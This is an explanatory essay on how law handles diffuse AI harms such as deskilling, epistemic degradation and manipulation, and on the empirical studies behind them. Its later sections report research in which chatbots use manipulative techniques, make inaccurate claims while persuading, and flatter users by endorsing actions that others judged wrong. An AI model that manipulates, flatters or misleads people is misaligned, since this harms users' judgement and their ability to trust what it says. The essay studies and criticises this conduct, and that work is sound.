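# Diffuse harms from AI and the limits of legally protected interests

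## What a protected interest is and how a harm can lack one

A diffuse harm is a loss spread over so many people, or falling on something so widely shared, that no identifiable person can show they were individually harmed. Air pollution is a familiar example. Researchers now describe some effects of artificial intelligence (AI) in a similar way, including people losing skills, beliefs shifting or converging, and humans gradually losing influence over institutions. These effects fit poorly into law because a legal claim usually requires a protected interest, meaning something the law guards, such as health, property, privacy or free elections, and a person who can show damage to it.

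Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, give the example of a user who keeps asking an AI assistant whether a disagreement proves that other people cannot be trusted. Each reply acknowledges the user's distress, offers a plausible reading of events and contains nothing prohibited. Over many sessions, however, the assistant may keep validating the same account and tailor its reassurance to what the user has accepted before, making other explanations harder for the user to consider. Li and colleagues do not claim that every system behaves this way.

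Suppose an AI's replies leave a million people each slightly less willing to hear the other side. None of them has a legal case, because none has a bill, a diagnosis or a false statement to show a lawyer, and none can point to the reply that did the damage.

### Harm as a setback to an interest

Most legal writing on AI harm borrows its definition from the American philosopher Joel Feinberg, whose *Harm to Others* (1984) is about when the state may use criminal law. *Algorithmic Harms and Algorithmic Wrongs* (Diberardino, Baleshta and Stark, 2024) quotes his definition of harm as "the thwarting, setting back, or defeating of an interest". People have an interest in something when its condition makes them better or worse off. Feinberg's examples include physical integrity, intellectual acuity and a tolerable social environment, so a lost skill or a worse supply of information counts as a setback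 under his definition.

Under this comparative definition, an activity harms people if it leaves them worse off than they would have been without it. Diberardino and colleagues list several difficulties with this. If a harmful event prevents a worse one, it doesn't count as a harm. People can also adapt to a loss until they no longer feel it, even though any reasonable onlooker would still call it a loss. Someone who has never learned to write without a machine, for example, may be quite content. And some experiences are unpleasant without setting back any interest. Feinberg called these hurts and offences and distinguished them from harm.

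The law usually requires a wrong as well as a setback, and for Feinberg a wrong means treating someone in a morally indefensible way. An attacker whom the victim injures in self-defence suffers a setback but is not wronged, and the same is true of an employee whom an automated system justifiably selects for redundancy. In an earlier essay, Feinberg observed that bad luck or an earthquake can defeat an interest, but only human beings, alone or in organisations, can "invade" one, and a person suffers harm in the usual legal sense only when that happens.

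Diberardino and colleagues complain that scholars of AI merge setbacks to interests with wrongs. They criticize, among others, the definition that Smuha (2021) draws from Feinberg in *Beyond the individual*: "a wrongful setback to or thwarting of an interest". The complaint matters less in law than in ethics. Feinberg too counted only setbacks that were also wrongs when setting limits to criminal law, and the combined definition is the right one for deciding whether a claim exists. But the setback and the wrong need separate proof, and with diffuse AI harms the wrong is often harder to prove. If a whole profession loses a skill because each member sensibly used a good tool, the loss may be real but look more like a misfortune than a wrong.

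The way data protection law is written adds to the difficulty. In *Why AI Harm Escapes Accountability in the New Information Economy*, Cofone argues that it generally holds companies accountable only when they break a promise in a privacy policy or fail to follow a predefined rule. A company that complies with both can still cause harm through what its systems infer about people. Cofone contrasts this with driving, where a motorist who kept to the speed limit may still be liable for negligence.

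### How legal systems choose what to protect

No legal system protects every interest that people have. German criminal lawyers have developed an unusually explicit theory of which interests criminal law should protect. Its central term is *Rechtsgut*, literally "legal good", meaning a good that criminal law exists to protect. *Old wine in a new bottle* (Ouwerkerk, 2022) explains that, under this doctrine, protecting such goods is the only legitimate purpose of criminal law. A legislature that creates an offence must say which good the offence protects, and the forbidden conduct must be of a kind that does or can violate that good. The idea has spread widely, including to Latin America, and Brazilian lawyers call it *bem jurídico*.

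The concept arose in response to an older theory that required every crime to have a victim. Around 1800 the jurist P.J.A. Feuerbach held that every crime violates an individual's right. Dubber (2005) recounts in *The Promise of German Criminal Law* that this excluded offences against morality or religion, which everybody, including Feuerbach, still treated as crimes. In 1834 Johann Birnbaum proposed instead that a crime violates or threatens a good that the state guarantees, which allowed for offences with no individual victim. By the end of the century Karl Binding had defined a legal good as anything the legislature considers valuable and therefore protects through norms.

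Dubber divides present-day German scholars into positivists and normativists. Positivists follow Binding and take the list of legal goods from the statutes. Normativists want to use the concept of a legal good to determine what the legislature may punish. Claus Roxin, a normativist, argues in *The Legislation Critical Concept of Goods-in-law under Scrutiny* that legal goods are whatever is necessary for individuals to develop freely, for their basic rights to be real, and for a state built on those aims to function. On this view, West Germany had no right to punish consensual homosexual acts between adults, as it did until 1969. History gives normativists a reason to want such a limit. Dubber finds in Roxin's textbook that lawyers have at some time called the currency, the environment, the administration of law and the "purity of German blood" legal goods.

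Both camps accept collective goods, which belong to nobody in particular. A leading positivist textbook lists traffic safety, the incorruptibility of public officials and the public peace next to life and property. Bribing an official is a crime even if no citizen can show a personal loss from it. Environmental offences are a current example. *Umweltdelikte, §§ 324 ff. StGB* (Heinrich, 2024), a German teaching outline, lists the individual environmental media as supra-individual legal goods. It is still disputed whether the code protects them for their own sake or as the basis of human life.

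German theory also offers ways to distinguish real collective goods from spurious ones. Roxin endorses a test by Luís Greco: lawyers may not invoke a collective good to justify an offence if every impairment of that good necessarily impairs an individual good as well, because the individual good then supplies the whole justification. Roxin adds that goods of "unseizable abstraction" do not qualify. Reliable public knowledge is a shared good, meaning that a whole community benefits from it and no one owns a separate part of it. It would probably pass Greco's test, since the common stock of knowledge can deteriorate without each error injuring somebody. Roxin's rule against abstraction is a more serious obstacle. So is the requirement that the forbidden conduct be capable of violating the good, because a single misleading answer from a chatbot hardly affects what a society knows.

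These tests do not bind parliament. In 2008 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court upheld the ban on sexual relations between siblings and held that the doctrine of legal goods cannot narrow the legislature's powers. Roxin thinks the decision was wrong, but under it parliament is free to protect a new collective good, subject to ordinary constitutional limits such as freedom of speech. Roxin also treats criminal law as the last resort. Civil law, permit requirements and administrative controls protect legal goods too, and they may still address a harm that no criminal offence covers.

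English-speaking lawyers have no equivalent doctrine. They tend to invoke John Stuart Mill's harm principle, under which the state may coerce people only to prevent harm to others. Dubber points out that the principle does not settle which harms should count. In practice, the protected interests are the ones that constitutions, statutes and earlier court decisions have recognised.

### What "no identifiable victim" can mean

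Smuha, a legal scholar at KU Leuven, sorts AI harms by who holds the interest. If a facial recognition system makes more errors with people of colour, a person it wrongly singles out suffers individual harm. Together, all the people it treats this way suffer collective harm, which is just the sum of their individual harms. Everyone, including people the system never scans, also has an interest in living in a society that treats its citizens equally, and Smuha calls the damage to that interest societal harm.

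The distinction between individual and public goods does not depend on society having interests beyond those of its members. The German criminal lawyer Helmut Frister, whom Roxin cites, holds that both ultimately serve individuals. Violating an individual good directly reduces one person's opportunities, while violating a public good indirectly reduces everyone's. This difference is enough to explain why a lawsuit built around one person's injury can miss most of the damage.

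People often say that diffuse harms have no identifiable victim. The phrase covers three distinct situations, each with a different legal obstacle.

Sometimes many victims each lose very little. Suppose an AI pricing system overcharges ten million customers by fifty cents each. The total is five million dollars, and every customer could produce a receipt. The only obstacle is that fifty cents is too little to sue over. Smuha calls this the threshold problem. A procedure that pools the claims can largely solve it.

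In other cases, we can count the victims but not identify them. Suppose doctors who have grown used to a detection tool now work without it and miss 60 tumours in every 10,000 patients, where they used to miss 50. Ten patients are worse off, perhaps fatally. All sixty may learn that a doctor missed their tumour, but each has only a one-in-six chance of being among the extra ten, and no examination will show which ones they are. The losses are large enough to justify a lawsuit, but no patient can prove causation.

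Damage to a shared good raises a different problem, because individuals have no separate share of the good to claim for. Smuha gives the example of courts and public authorities that rely on AI systems whose results the responsible officials cannot assess. A person who receives a bad decision may be able to challenge it, but the integrity of the justice system also matters to people who never go to court. Pooling their claims or gathering better evidence of who was affected does not solve this, so the law has to treat the good itself as protected.

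In Smuha's terms, the overcharged customers and the unlucky patients suffer collective harm, while the erosion of the justice system is a societal harm. One AI system can cause all of these harms at once.

The way a harm is caused can complicate any of these situations. Feinberg described accumulative harms, in which many people's actions together harm someone although no single action would have been enough. Kernohan (1995), in *Rights against Polluters*, gives the example of car exhaust. No single car emits enough to hurt anyone, but the fumes of many cars can build up to an unhealthy level. Some accumulative harms occur only once the contributions reach a tipping point. In others, each contribution adds an amount too small to notice. Kernohan argues that the language of rights works well against a single polluter but fails when pollution is both public and accumulative. It is hard to say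 which driver violated the right of the person with damaged lungs.

Feinberg's accumulative harm is still a harm to some person, as when smoke from a thousand chimneys gives someone asthma. Damage to a shared good is different, and can have a single cause, such as a factory that ruins a river everyone shares. AI systems can combine the two patterns, with many contributors together damaging a shared good. Smuha describes these contributors at three levels: the components inside a system, the staff of an organisation that uses it, and the network of organisations that use similar systems. At the last level, it may be impossible to identify a single problematic cause, and there may not be one.

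Li and colleagues also call a harm "accumulative" when it builds up over successive exchanges between a user and an AI system. This differs from the exhaust case in a legally important way, because the distrustful user has an obvious defendant. One company may have supplied every reply that user received, whereas a million drivers produce the smog.

### Four harms and five questions

Four kinds of diffuse harm recur in discussions of AI. Epistemic degradation is a decline in how well people or societies form true beliefs, check claims and keep knowledge varied. It could happen, for instance, if millions of people asked the same few systems their questions and adopted the same mistakes. Gradual manipulation is influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning over many exchanges, each of which may look harmless. Deskilling is losing an ability, or never acquiring it, because a machine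 does the task. Aggregate disempowerment happens when many separate decisions to hand work and judgement to machines combine to reduce people's influence over their own choices or the institutions that govern them.

A harm of any of these kinds has a legal home if it passes all of the following five questions.

1. Is anyone or anything worse off, and compared with what? The baseline might be life before the AI system, life without it today, or life with a safer version of it, and the answers can differ. Change alone proves nothing: Li and colleagues cite research in which people felt less lonely just after using AI companions. They also warn that an average can hide a subgroup that is doing badly. And while an investigator can copy and inspect a dangerous answer, a slow change in someone's confidence leaves no such record.

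2. Which protected interest does the loss set back? Some losses fit an interest that the law already recognises, as the overcharge fits property. Others require stretching, which means applying an existing protected interest to a kind of loss it has not covered before, without new legislation. It also matters what the law protects the interest against. A worker's income has protection against theft and none against a justified redundancy.

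3. Who may act on it? In court this is the question of standing, the legal entitlement to bring a particular claim. Individuals are often badly placed to use it. Smuha notes that they may never learn what an opaque system did to them (the knowledge gap problem) or may have agreed to it in return for some personal benefit (the egocentrism problem), even though the consequences also fall on people who agreed to nothing. A public authority may be able to act where they cannot, and Smuha's own proposals, which draw on environmental law, would let members of the public act without showing individual harm.

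4. Can anyone trace the loss to a defendant? Li and colleagues give the example of a user who becomes more isolated while using an assistant. The assistant may have contributed to the isolation, the user may have turned to it out of loneliness, or both. Showing that one followed the other does not settle the matter. Societal harms also tend to appear long after the conduct that produced them, when other causes have had time to mix in.

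5. Could an order reduce it? A refund fully repairs a fifty-cent overcharge. Money does much less for a skill that has lapsed or a court system that people have stopped trusting. An order can also change future conduct: a judge or regulator might require the assistant's maker to alter how it responds to repeated requests for reassurance. That would protect later users, but it would do little for those whose views of their friends have already hardened.

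## Showing that people have lost skills

To test whether people have lost a skill through using AI, researchers can take the tool away and see how well people do without it. Evidence that people make less effort while using the tool is not enough, because someone who has ChatGPT draft a letter may still be able to write a good one unaided.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, expresses the change in a person's skill as K₁ − K₀, where K₀ is what the person can do unaided at the start and K₁ is what they can do unaided after a period of using AI. Fan wants the later measurement to include a delayed test and some unfamiliar problems, because people can do well straight after practising but retain little. What people produce with AI's help is a separate quantity, and it can rise while their skill falls.

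Even a correct measurement of how a person's skill has changed can mislead without a comparison group. Suppose a student scores 40 on an unaided test in September, studies with a chatbot and scores 50 in December, while similar classmates without the chatbot go from 40 to 60. The student has improved, but probably by ten points less than they would have without the chatbot. This form of deskilling is a failure to acquire an ability. A surgeon whose unaided results get worse has lost an ability, and the natural baseline is the surgeon's own earlier results.

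The surgeon may also have records from before and after starting to use AI, but the student can only point to an average gap between groups. That gap does not show how much any one student failed to learn.

### Doctors who already had the skill

The best-known evidence that people have lost a skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor passes a camera through the bowel to look for growths. Some growths, called adenomas, can turn into cancer, and removing them helps prevent it. The share of examinations in which the doctor finds at least one adenoma is a standard measure of quality.

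Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four Polish centres that introduced an AI tool in late 2021. The tool marks suspected growths on the doctor's screen. It was active only on some days, so the doctors still did some examinations without it. The researchers compared 795 unaided colonoscopies from about three months before the tool arrived with 648 from about three months after. The same 19 doctors worked in both periods, and each had already performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Their detection rate fell from 28.4% to 22.4%, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The drop remained after adjusting for the patients' age and sex.

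For every 1,000 patients, the doctors found an adenoma in 284 before the tool arrived and in 224 afterwards, or 60 fewer. In the later period, 776 of every 1,000 patients were told that the doctor had found no adenoma. If the two groups of patients were alike, 716 of them would have been told the same before the tool arrived, and the other 60 had an adenoma that the doctors would previously have found. Nobody can identify those 60, but each of the 776 has about a one-in-thirteen chance of being among them.

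This sum assumes that the two groups of patients were alike, and there is reason to doubt it. Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme on 1 January 2022, partway through the second period. The centres used the spare capacity to take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations rose from 795 to 1,382. The new patients may have had fewer adenomas. With the tool, doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of patients, which was also below the earlier unaided rate, although that difference was not statistically significant after adjustment. Budzyń and colleagues suggest that previous trials exaggerated the tool's benefit because doctors in the comparison groups had become worse at working without it. But a change in patients would also produce lower rates both with and without the tool.

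The study had no comparison group of doctors who never used the tool. The drop was largest at the centres that had started with the highest detection rates, so it may partly reflect chance, since unusually high rates tend to fall back. It is also unclear how much the missed growths mattered. The average number of advanced adenomas, the more dangerous kind, was 0.062 per examination before and 0.063 after, but the study was too small to rule out a fall of nearly half.

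A Norwegian trial has since produced a different result. Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026), in *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had an AI tool, while they used it, and after the researchers took it away. They measured the share of colonoscopies in which the doctor found a polyp at least 5 millimetres across. Among experienced doctors, this was 28.3% before, 26.7% with the tool and 27.2% after. Among less experienced doctors, it was 31.9%, 39.5% and 36.3%. Neither group's unaided performance changed significantly.

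Pedersen and colleagues offer an explanation for the difference between the two studies, both of which Yuichi Mori worked on. The Polish doctors were still using the tool on other days when the researchers measured their unaided work, whereas the Norwegian doctors had stopped using it. The effect in Poland may therefore have been temporary. Budzyń and colleagues suspected that doctors who get used to the tool become less motivated and less focused without it. That would be a lapse of attention, from which a doctor could recover, but a patient whose adenoma the doctor missed would be no better off than if the doctor had lost skill.

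The Norwegian result does not rule out a lasting loss. For the experienced doctors, the margin of error includes a fall of roughly five percentage points, and some of the less experienced doctors did very few examinations in the last phase. Pedersen and colleagues also describe a three-year study by Okumura and colleagues in which unaided detection rates held steady after an AI tool was introduced. An editorial about that study is titled *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, but three years of ordinary experience could have hidden a loss. There is little evidence about clinical skills generally. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study with direct evidence of deskilling, the Polish one.

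### Students and programmers who learn less

Experiments on learning have a stronger design than the Polish study because researchers can randomly assign the tool. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning*, ran such an experiment with nearly a thousand students at a Turkish high school. In each of four maths sessions, a teacher reviewed a topic, then students practised problems and took an exam without any help. Some classes practised with textbooks and notes. Others used GPT Base, a chatbot much like ChatGPT, or GPT Tutor. The researchers gave GPT Tutor the correct solutions and teachers' advice on common mistakes, and instructed it to offer hints without revealing the answer.

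Students who practised with GPT Base scored 48% higher on the practice problems but 17% lower on the exam than students who practised without AI. GPT Tutor raised practice scores by 127% but had little effect on exam scores. The working paper *Generative AI Can Harm Learning* attributes the harm mainly to students relying on GPT Base for answers. Their most common message to it was "What is the answer?", and they did not notice that they had learned less.

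Students took the exam straight after the practice, so the experiment shows that they learned less in those lessons, but not how long the gap lasted. It also supplies two of the baselines that a legal claim might use. Students with GPT Base scored 5.4 points out of 100 lower than students who had no AI, and about 5 points lower than students who had the safer version. The second comparison lets a claimant answer the objection that the only alternative was to do without the technology.

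*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) reports a smaller experiment with programmers, done as part of research at Anthropic, which makes the AI system Claude. Shen and Tamkin asked 52 people who already used the programming language Python to complete two tasks with a software library that was new to them. Half had an AI assistant that could write all the code. Everyone then took a quiz without AI. The AI group averaged 50% and the other group 67%, according to the software news site InfoQ (2026). The paper also gives the gap as 4.15 points out of 27, which is closer to 15 percentage points. The AI group was not significantly faster at the tasks, and the gap in quiz scores was largest on questions about finding errors in code.

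Both experiments report a loss of 17%, but the figures are easy to confuse because they are calculated differently. In Turkey, the AI group scored about 27 out of 100 and the comparison group about 32, and the 17% is a proportion of the comparison group's score. Among the programmers, the gap was 17 percentage points, or about 25% of the comparison group's score.

Shen and Tamkin also had trouble finding people who would work without AI. In their first pilot, 35% of the participants in the no-AI group used AI anyway. In the next, about 25% did, despite a warning. The researchers changed recruitment platforms and checked screen recordings before running the main experiment. A study without such checks could miss a real loss of skill, because some participants in its no-AI group would have used AI.

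Several other studies found similar results. Fan describes trials by Liu and colleagues (2026) with 1,222 participants, in which AI help improved immediate results but then harmed unaided performance, mostly among people who had asked for solutions instead of hints. In an experiment by Barcaui (2025), students who had used a chatbot without restrictions scored eleven percentage points lower on a surprise test 45 days later. Rismanchian and colleagues (2026) examined 3.2 million interactions on an online learning platform and found that after ChatGPT's release, students spent less time on problems that AI could easily solve. Their scores fell on supervised tests of what they remembered but rose on unsupervised ones, so the unsupervised scores alone would have made it look as if learning had improved.

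### When AI helps people learn

Other experiments have found that AI improves learning. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), Contractor and Reyes gave some of 211 students access to an AI assistant while they studied, and then tested everyone under supervision without it. Access raised scores by about a quarter of a standard deviation, enough to move an average student to roughly the 60th percentile. A smaller gain remained a week later. Some students broke the rules during the first test, but excluding them did not eliminate the gain.

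According to Fan's summary, the students who gained most had asked the assistant to explain things. Those who had it write text for them lost their gains once they no longer had it. Shen and Tamkin saw a similar split among their programmers. Those who asked only conceptual questions averaged 65% on the quiz, close to the group without AI, while those who handed over all the coding averaged 39%. These subgroups had seven and four members, respectively. The programmers also chose how to use the tool, so perhaps the more motivated ones asked for explanations and would have learned more anyway.

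The same problem affects *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), a study of logic puzzles. Participants who asked for AI help later solved 3.42 items a minute without it, compared with 3.86 for those who had never asked, but weaker solvers may have been more likely to ask. The problem also limits *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026), which tracks 10,419 competitive programmers over several years. Signs of AI use were associated with slower improvement among ordinary users, but not among those listed on the rosters of elite contests.

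Stronger evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign participants to different tool designs, as the one in Turkey did. Fan describes another, by Kumar and colleagues (2026), in which 968 adults practised responding to people with empathy. The participants did the talking, with the AI commenting on their attempts, and improved by almost one standard deviation. Whether a tool builds a skill or hinders it can therefore depend on whether it leaves the work to the learner or supplies the answers.

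None of this establishes that whole populations are losing skills. As Fan points out, the largest controlled experiments involve roughly a thousand people, while the companies that hold records of millions of conversations do not test what their users can do without AI. AI researchers have paid the question little attention. For *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of about 18,000 papers from leading AI conferences in 2025 and found ten on threats to cognition or mental health and none on deskilling.

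### Brain readings and self-reports

The study that drew the most public attention, *Your Brain on ChatGPT* (Kosmyna et al., 2025), did not measure a lost skill directly. In this preprint from the MIT Media Lab, 54 people wrote essays while scalp electrodes recorded their brain activity. One group used ChatGPT, another used a search engine and the third had no tools. Over three sessions, the ChatGPT users showed the weakest connectivity, a measure of how closely activity in different parts of the brain is coordinated. They also felt the least ownership of their essays and had the most trouble quoting from them. Only 18 participants took part in a fourth session, in which those who had been using ChatGPT wrote without it, and some of the differences persisted. Kosmyna and colleagues called the effect "cognitive debt".

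In *Comment on: Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) calculate that a study of this kind needed about 159 participants. They also object that the original researchers ran up to 1,000 statistical tests without adequately explaining how they corrected for chance findings, and reported one result from the fourth session in opposite directions in two places.

Their more basic objection would apply to a larger study too. Weaker connectivity may reflect a different strategy, a shift of attention or lower motivation rather than a loss of ability. Trouble quoting an essay does not prove that someone writes worse, since people can hardly be expected to remember sentences they did not write. The same caution applies to part of *Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (2026), an experiment with 55 students. Right after the session, 85% of those who had worked without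 AI could accurately recall a line of their own code, compared with 48% of those who had used it. The AI users' lower scores on the rest of the quiz are better evidence that they had learned less.

Self-reports cannot replace a test either. *Thinking Less, Trusting More* (2026), based on a survey of 299 students, raises the possibility of a cycle in which students delegate work, become less able to do it and then delegate more, but the survey did not measure whether their abilities had declined. Students' own impressions can be unreliable. Among the Turkish students, those with GPT Base did not realise they had learned less, and those with GPT Tutor wrongly thought they had done better on the exam. This also matters in court, where Florida has relied on studies of AI's cognitive effects.

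### Whether a lost skill matters if the tool is always available

Many people can no longer do long division or find their way across a city with a paper map. Since they have calculators and satellite navigation, few regard this as an injury. The same reasoning implies that testing people without AI is like testing accountants without their spreadsheets, and that the fair comparison is between how people performed before AI and how they perform with it.

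The reply is good where a tool is dependable and people can easily tell when it goes wrong. It also fits the idea of harm as a setback to an interest, because a person who can still get everything the skill provided may have lost little of value. But some people value a skill for its own sake, and the reply holds only if the tool makes up for the loss. The Polish figures leave room for doubt about that. If doctors' unaided detection really fell by six percentage points, switching the tool on recovered only about half of the drop.

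Tools also sometimes stop working. Bastani and colleagues cite aviation, where the US Federal Aviation Administration has recommended that pilots limit their use of autopilot so that they can still fly safely when it fails. In medicine, a sudden outage would resemble the days in Poland when doctors who were used to the tool had to work without it. The Norwegian results are somewhat reassuring about longer interruptions, since doctors who had given up the tool performed about as well as before.

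Even a tool that never goes offline can make mistakes, and checking its work often takes the skill that people have stopped practising. GPT Base answered the Turkish practice problems correctly only about half the time. Newer models make far fewer errors in school maths, so the calculator argument is stronger there than it was in 2023, when the experiment took place. The argument is weaker for programming in safety-critical systems, where a rare error can be serious and hard to spot. Shen and Tamkin's participants had fallen furthest behind in the ability they would need to find such an error. A second AI system could check the first, but someone would still have to judge whether the checker was reliable.

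The argument is weakest for training. An experienced doctor or programmer who uses AI can draw on years of unaided practice, but a beginner may never get that practice. Fan cites economists who worry that automating entry-level tasks will remove the work through which junior staff learn, and early studies that found less junior hiring at firms that adopt AI. Those studies did not measure skill. Using AI in training is also not always harmful. *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* (Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues, 2025) found that Polish doctors who had learned colonoscopy with an AI tool did better on later quality measures than those who had trained conventionally, although the study covered only six doctors. If training did fail, the loss might not show for years, because people who learned before AI would still be there to catch the mistakes.

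## Showing that beliefs have been manipulated or shared knowledge has worsened

Taking an AI tool away shows whether someone has lost a skill, but there is no such simple test for manipulation. A person who changes their mind after talking to a chatbot may have been tricked or may have learned something.

People who worry about AI and belief often claim both that AI changes what individuals believe by improper means and that a society's shared knowledge is becoming less accurate or less varied. Either can be true without the other. A chatbot might use guilt to push a parent into accepting that a safe vaccine is safe, which would be manipulation but would leave public knowledge no worse. A million people might ask the same honest assistant about a war and come away with the same gaps in their understanding, although nobody had manipulated them. Proving manipulation takes evidence of how an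 AI system influenced particular people, while proving that shared knowledge has worsened means measuring what a whole community knows or publishes.

### Chatbots that argue about politics

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) reports three experiments with 76,977 adults in the UK. Participants rated their agreement with political statements on a 100-point scale before and after discussing an issue with a chatbot for about nine minutes. The researchers instructed the chatbot to argue for a particular position. A control group had no persuasive conversation.

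On average, the conversations moved opinions by 9.4 points, 41% to 52% more than a 200-word message written by the same AI model. A month after participants talked to GPT-4o, one of OpenAI's models, 36% to 42% of the original effect remained.

Using personal details to tailor arguments to each person, which many people fear AI will do, moved opinions by less than one additional point. The model's training and instructions mattered more. The most effective instruction was to provide facts and evidence, which moved opinions by 10.6 points, compared with 8.3 for an instruction simply to be persuasive.

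Hackenburg and colleagues used an AI system, which they had checked against professional fact-checkers, to rate the accuracy of 466,769 claims from the conversations. It rated 81% of them as accurate, but the settings that made chatbots more persuasive tended to make them less accurate. When one version of GPT-4o was told to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of settings would move opinions by 15.9 points. Conversations with those settings contained about 22 checkable claims each, of which six or seven (30%) were inaccurate, compared with about one in an average conversation.

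The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. When the researchers told one model to make things up, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. They also did not find that inaccurate claims added to persuasion after accounting for the total number of claims. The errors seem more like a by-product of making so many claims. This would be a problem for anyone who sued over deception, because a voter might prove that a chatbot made six false claims but be unable to show that those, rather than the sixteen true ones, had changed their mind.

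The experiments show what chatbots can do when told to persuade. The researchers also paid participants and say it is unclear whether people would choose to have such long political discussions with an AI. Ordinary assistants may have less influence. In an experiment by Rathje and colleagues (2025) on four divisive political issues, standard models had no effect on attitudes.

### Harm in the process and harm in the outcome

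Even a large change of opinion does not show that a chatbot used improper means. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind study, gives exploiting people's biases and misrepresenting information as examples of manipulation, and distinguishes two kinds of harm. Process harm lies in the attempt itself, which fails to respect the person's own reasoning whether or not it succeeds. Outcome harm occurs only if the person's beliefs or behaviour change in a way that is bad for them. If a chatbot invents a deadline to sell a customer an unsuitable pension and the customer ignores the pitch, there is process harm but no outcome harm.

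Akbulut and colleagues looked for both in nine experiments with 10,101 people in the UK, the US and India. Participants gave an opinion on a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe fund and a risky one, or chose between two food supplements. About a third then read cards that favoured one side. The others talked to Google's Gemini 3 Pro, which had a hidden instruction to argue for one side. The researchers also told the model to use manipulative techniques with half of these participants, and not to invent misinformation or deceive with the other half. Participants could then act on their views, for example by signing a petition or giving up part of their payment.

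In the policy conversations, 30.3% of the model's replies contained a manipulative technique when the researchers had told it to use such techniques, and 8.8% did when they had not. Yet this instruction usually made no significant difference to what participants believed or did. On public policy, both versions of the chatbot generally changed more minds than the cards, but neither was clearly more persuasive than the other. Some techniques may have backfired. Participants were less likely to move towards the model's position in conversations where it appealed to fear or guilt, and more likely to do so where it disparaged other groups. These are correlations, and the researchers did not correct for the number of tests they ran.

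The two harms therefore need separate proof. A transcript full of appeals to guilt does not show that anyone's mind changed, and if someone's mind did change, honest arguments in the same conversation could have caused it. Process harm is easier to document, since the company may have kept the transcript. But some laws, including the EU's AI Act, prohibit manipulation only if it causes or is likely to cause significant harm.

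Evidence of outcome harm will usually be indirect, because researchers cannot ethically inflict serious harm on participants. The funds and supplements in these experiments were fictitious. Results may not carry over from one country to another, since participants in India differed significantly from those in the UK and the US in 22 of 24 comparisons. The experiments also tested only one-to-one conversations, so they do not show how small harms to many people might add up.

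### Chatbots that agree too much

An AI assistant can distort people's judgement without being instructed to persuade them, by telling them what they want to hear. Researchers call this sycophancy. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 AI models and found that they endorsed users' actions 49% more often than humans did. The researchers also gave the models posts from an online forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, using only posts where the forum's members had decided that the writer was in the wrong. The models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

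Cheng and colleagues then studied the effect on users in three experiments with 2,405 people. In one, 800 participants discussed a quarrel from their own lives with a chatbot that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. On a seven-point scale, those with the approving chatbot ended up 1.04 points more convinced that they were right and 0.49 points less willing to apologise or make amends. They also trusted the chatbot more and were more inclined to use it again. In another experiment, participants who were told that an AI had written a reply trusted it less, but it influenced them just as much.

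These results show a difference between two chatbots, but not that the approving one left people worse off than using no chatbot, because the disapproving one may have made people less sure of themselves. Cheng and colleagues acknowledge that they had no neutral version for comparison. When they tried neutral replies, readers often took them as approval.

Conlon and Schwardmann (2026), in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, compared decisions made with and without a chatbot. Their 1,500 participants each made ten decisions from a set of 30, such as how to invest money or how much to share with a stranger. Participants first said which way they were leaning. They then decided alone, after talking to an ordinary chatbot, or after talking to one instructed to be more sycophantic.

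The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic, giving 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. People who had leaned in opposite directions still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together after talking to it, although 82% of 249 surveyed researchers had predicted that it would push people further in the direction they were leaning. On questions with a correct answer, participants' accuracy improved by 0.12 standard deviations. Conlon and Schwardmann conclude that the useful information in the chatbot's replies outweighed the flattery. The more sycophantic version brought people together less, and its users' results did not differ significantly from those of people who decided alone.

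These findings are compatible with those of Cheng and colleagues. A chatbot has plenty of independent information about investing but only one side's account of a quarrel, so in a quarrel there may be little to offset the flattery. Even on questions of fact, better information does not always outweigh flattery. Conlon and Schwardmann cite an experiment by Batista and Griffiths (2026) suggesting that AI can strengthen people's tendency to look for evidence for what they already think.

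As with the Turkish students, the baseline matters. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants were on average no worse off than with no AI, and on some questions they did better. Someone harmed by flattery would have a stronger argument by comparing the assistant with a less sycophantic version, since making the chatbot more sycophantic removed part of its moderating effect.

### When a change of mind is a loss

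AI persuasion can also correct false beliefs. In *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024), Costello, Pennycook and Rand asked people to describe a conspiracy theory they believed and then had a chatbot argue against it. Belief in the theory fell by about 20% on average, and the reduction lasted at least two months. On a measurement scale, this change looks much like the shifts Hackenburg and colleagues found, but few people would call it an injury.

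A shift in people's beliefs, opinions or choices during an experiment is therefore not enough to show harm. For a factual belief, researchers would have to show that people became less accurate than they would otherwise have been, and for a personal decision, that people chose something that served their own aims less well. Many political questions have no correct answer, so a move from 40 to 50 on an opinion scale is not in itself a loss. A complaint about such a move has to be about the process that caused it rather than the outcome.

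Suppose 1,000 savers consult an AI assistant and 300 of them choose a risky fund, while 200 out of 1,000 similar savers choose it after reading a neutral leaflet. The assistant has increased the number by about 100. Those people may have made a good choice if they can keep their money invested through a fall in the market, but if most of them will need it within a year, the assistant has probably harmed them as a group. This also assumes that the leaflet is a fair comparison. If most savers would otherwise have gone to a salesman on commission, who would have steered 400 of them into the risky fund, the assistant has left the group better off.

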